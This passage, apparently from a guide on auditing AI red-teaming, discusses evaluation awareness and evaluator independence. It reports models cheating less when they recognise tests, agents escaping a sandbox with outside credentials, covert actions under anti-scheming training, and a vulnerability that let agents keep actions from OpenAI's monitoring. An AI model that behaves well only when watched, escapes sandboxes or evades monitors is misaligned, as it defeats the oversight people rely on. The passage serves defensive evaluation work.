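Measurements of the effect on behaviour range from almost nothing to a nearly fivefold fall in cheating. The largest is from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, in which peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

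peralice calls the result tentative, since the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment. The added sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well, which is different from the model guessing for itself. But another result points the same way. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the deliberate traps, yet it did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. A low cheating rate in obvious traps may therefore overstate how honest a model is elsewhere.

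Other studies found a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. Recognizing a test can even make an agent look worse. In Anthropic's simulated incident, models took harmful actions only after stating that nothing was real.

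It is also hard to tell how much of an improvement in test results is genuine. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained two models to reason about rules against deception. Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model's tests and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other's. OpenAI cautions in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the fall.

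A more recent case is easier to interpret. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Recognising the test probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier models, but Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, and its rate of voiced suspicion was only one point above that of Mythos 5.1. This comparison is rough because the sandbox and suspicion figures come from different tests.

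An agent that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied had some internal activity that distinguished tests from real use. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model, because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable. The evaluator was right to decline, since a clean assessment would have misled people.

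Researchers with access to a model's internals can reduce the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues on a model trained to behave differently in tests. After the researchers adjusted its internal activity, the model behaved in tests as it did with real users. A shop that rents its model can't do this, so it has to rely on realistic records, shadow runs and small live tests.

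The shop can also copy peralice's method and run the same attacks with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the results differ, the agent's behaviour depends on what it believes about its situation. Unchanged results are only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised the test without being told.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the agent recognises the test. Suppose the agent resists all 60 attacks but recognises the test in 40% of runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other 36 runs are informative, so the failure rate in real use could be as high as 8%, compared with 5% if all 60 were informative.

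### Red-teaming for show

Majumdar and colleagues argued in July 2025 that AI red-teaming had no agreed scope, structure or criteria and risked becoming a performance. They think an exercise is only for show unless someone tracks, ranks and fixes the problems it finds, and checks that the fixes caused no new ones.

They also object to waiting until a system is finished before red-teaming it. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and want a red team to challenge decisions at every stage, starting with whether the job needs AI at all. They want lawyers, managers and experts in the system's field to take part, and testers to study how people come to rely on the system. At the shop, a purely technical team could confirm that no attack gets a $260 refund past the approval queue without noticing that the support manager approves every request within three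 seconds.

The criticism is persuasive, but it doesn't measure how many exercises are empty. Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI. A small shop could hardly cover all seven stages every quarter, though it could ask the wider questions once a year. Some practice has also improved since 2025. Gray Swan, for example, has moved from testing models alone to testing production harnesses.

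Defenders of red-teaming can cite the flaws it finds. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The researchers also found a way for coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

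Both faults are serious, and a company could easily have relied on its monitoring without knowing about them. METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and concluded that attacks by outside researchers are valuable for finding vulnerabilities. METR has an interest in that conclusion because it invites other developers to work with it, but the specific faults at OpenAI are better evidence than any general endorsement.

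The OpenAI case also supports part of the critics' argument. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They tested the monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. An exercise can therefore find real faults and still leave outside readers unable to tell whether the system is now safe.

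### Who does the testing and who controls publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets two basic requirements. Evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The second requirement is hard to meet when the company pays its evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A large firm may not depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep that client happy.

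| | In-house team | Hired firm | Embedded outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Knows the agent and can test it every week | Brings new ideas and experience from other companies | Can examine internal records and question staff |
| Main weakness | Reports to managers who may want good news | Wants another contract | Works within access limits that the company sets |
| Who chooses the testers | The company | The company | The company usually chooses the organisation and may approve its staff |
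| Who controls publication | The company | Usually the company, under the contract | The evaluators in the best arrangements, subject to redactions |

These categories overlap, since Accenture is a hired firm that will also work inside Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between checking how a developer carried out its own assessment and testing the system with independent methods. A hired firm that only read the shop's test records could truthfully call its work an independent assessment, even though it never attacked the agent.

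Anthropic gives METR unusually strong publication rights. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

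The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on November 16, 2026, give the company more control. They cover METR, Apollo Research and two other research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides what they can access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

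Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's.

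Critics point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to interview employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

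Even so, these terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

The refund agent doesn't justify six resident researchers. The shop could use its own staff for the weekly tests and hire an outsider to run one of the four quarterly exercises each year. The contract should require the outsider to send the full report to the board and management at the same time, so that nobody can soften it first.

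### Questions to put to any report

1. Which version of the agent did the team test, and which live tools, permissions and users did it leave out?
2. Who were the testers, how long did they have, and how many planted faults did they find?
3. How did the replica differ from the live system, and who checked?
4. How many attacks reached the agent, and could the attackers change their approach after a failure?
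5. Who decided whether an attack had succeeded, and did they check the ledger and the logs?
6. Did the agent show signs of recognising the test, and did its behaviour change when it did?
7. What did the testers ask for and not get?
8. Who chose and paid the testers, and who could change the report before it reached the reader?
9. What has happened to each finding from the last exercise, and who confirmed the fixes?
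10. How long did staff take to stop the agent in the drill, and when did the last wrong action occur?

A reader with time for only one check should pick three runs at random from the test log and ask for their complete records. If the team can't produce the email, the tool calls and the final ledger, nobody can verify its summary. The shop may have a legitimate reason not to answer some of the questions, since a published attack could help a thief, but it can show the details to an auditor in private.

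### Signs of an empty programme

If the attacks are the same every quarter, the programme only checks whether old repairs still work. The report should list the attacks added since the last exercise and name whoever devised them.

A single report without serious findings may be good news. After several in a row, the next test should be harder, with different people, a stronger AI attacker and some planted faults. The reader should also check how the team defines "serious", because a manager can remove serious findings from a report by relabelling them, for example by calling a leaked address a minor issue.

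Findings that stay open are easy to spot if the report gives their dates. A finding that has been open for three quarters, with a new deadline each quarter, suggests that its owner lacks the authority or the money to fix it. Closed findings need checking too, especially if the developer who made the fix also closed the finding, or if the same fault returns under a new name.

A programme that doesn't include a drill tests the agent but not the people who must stop it. If a year passes without even a tabletop discussion, the board has no evidence that anyone at the shop can cut off the agent's payments in the middle of the night.
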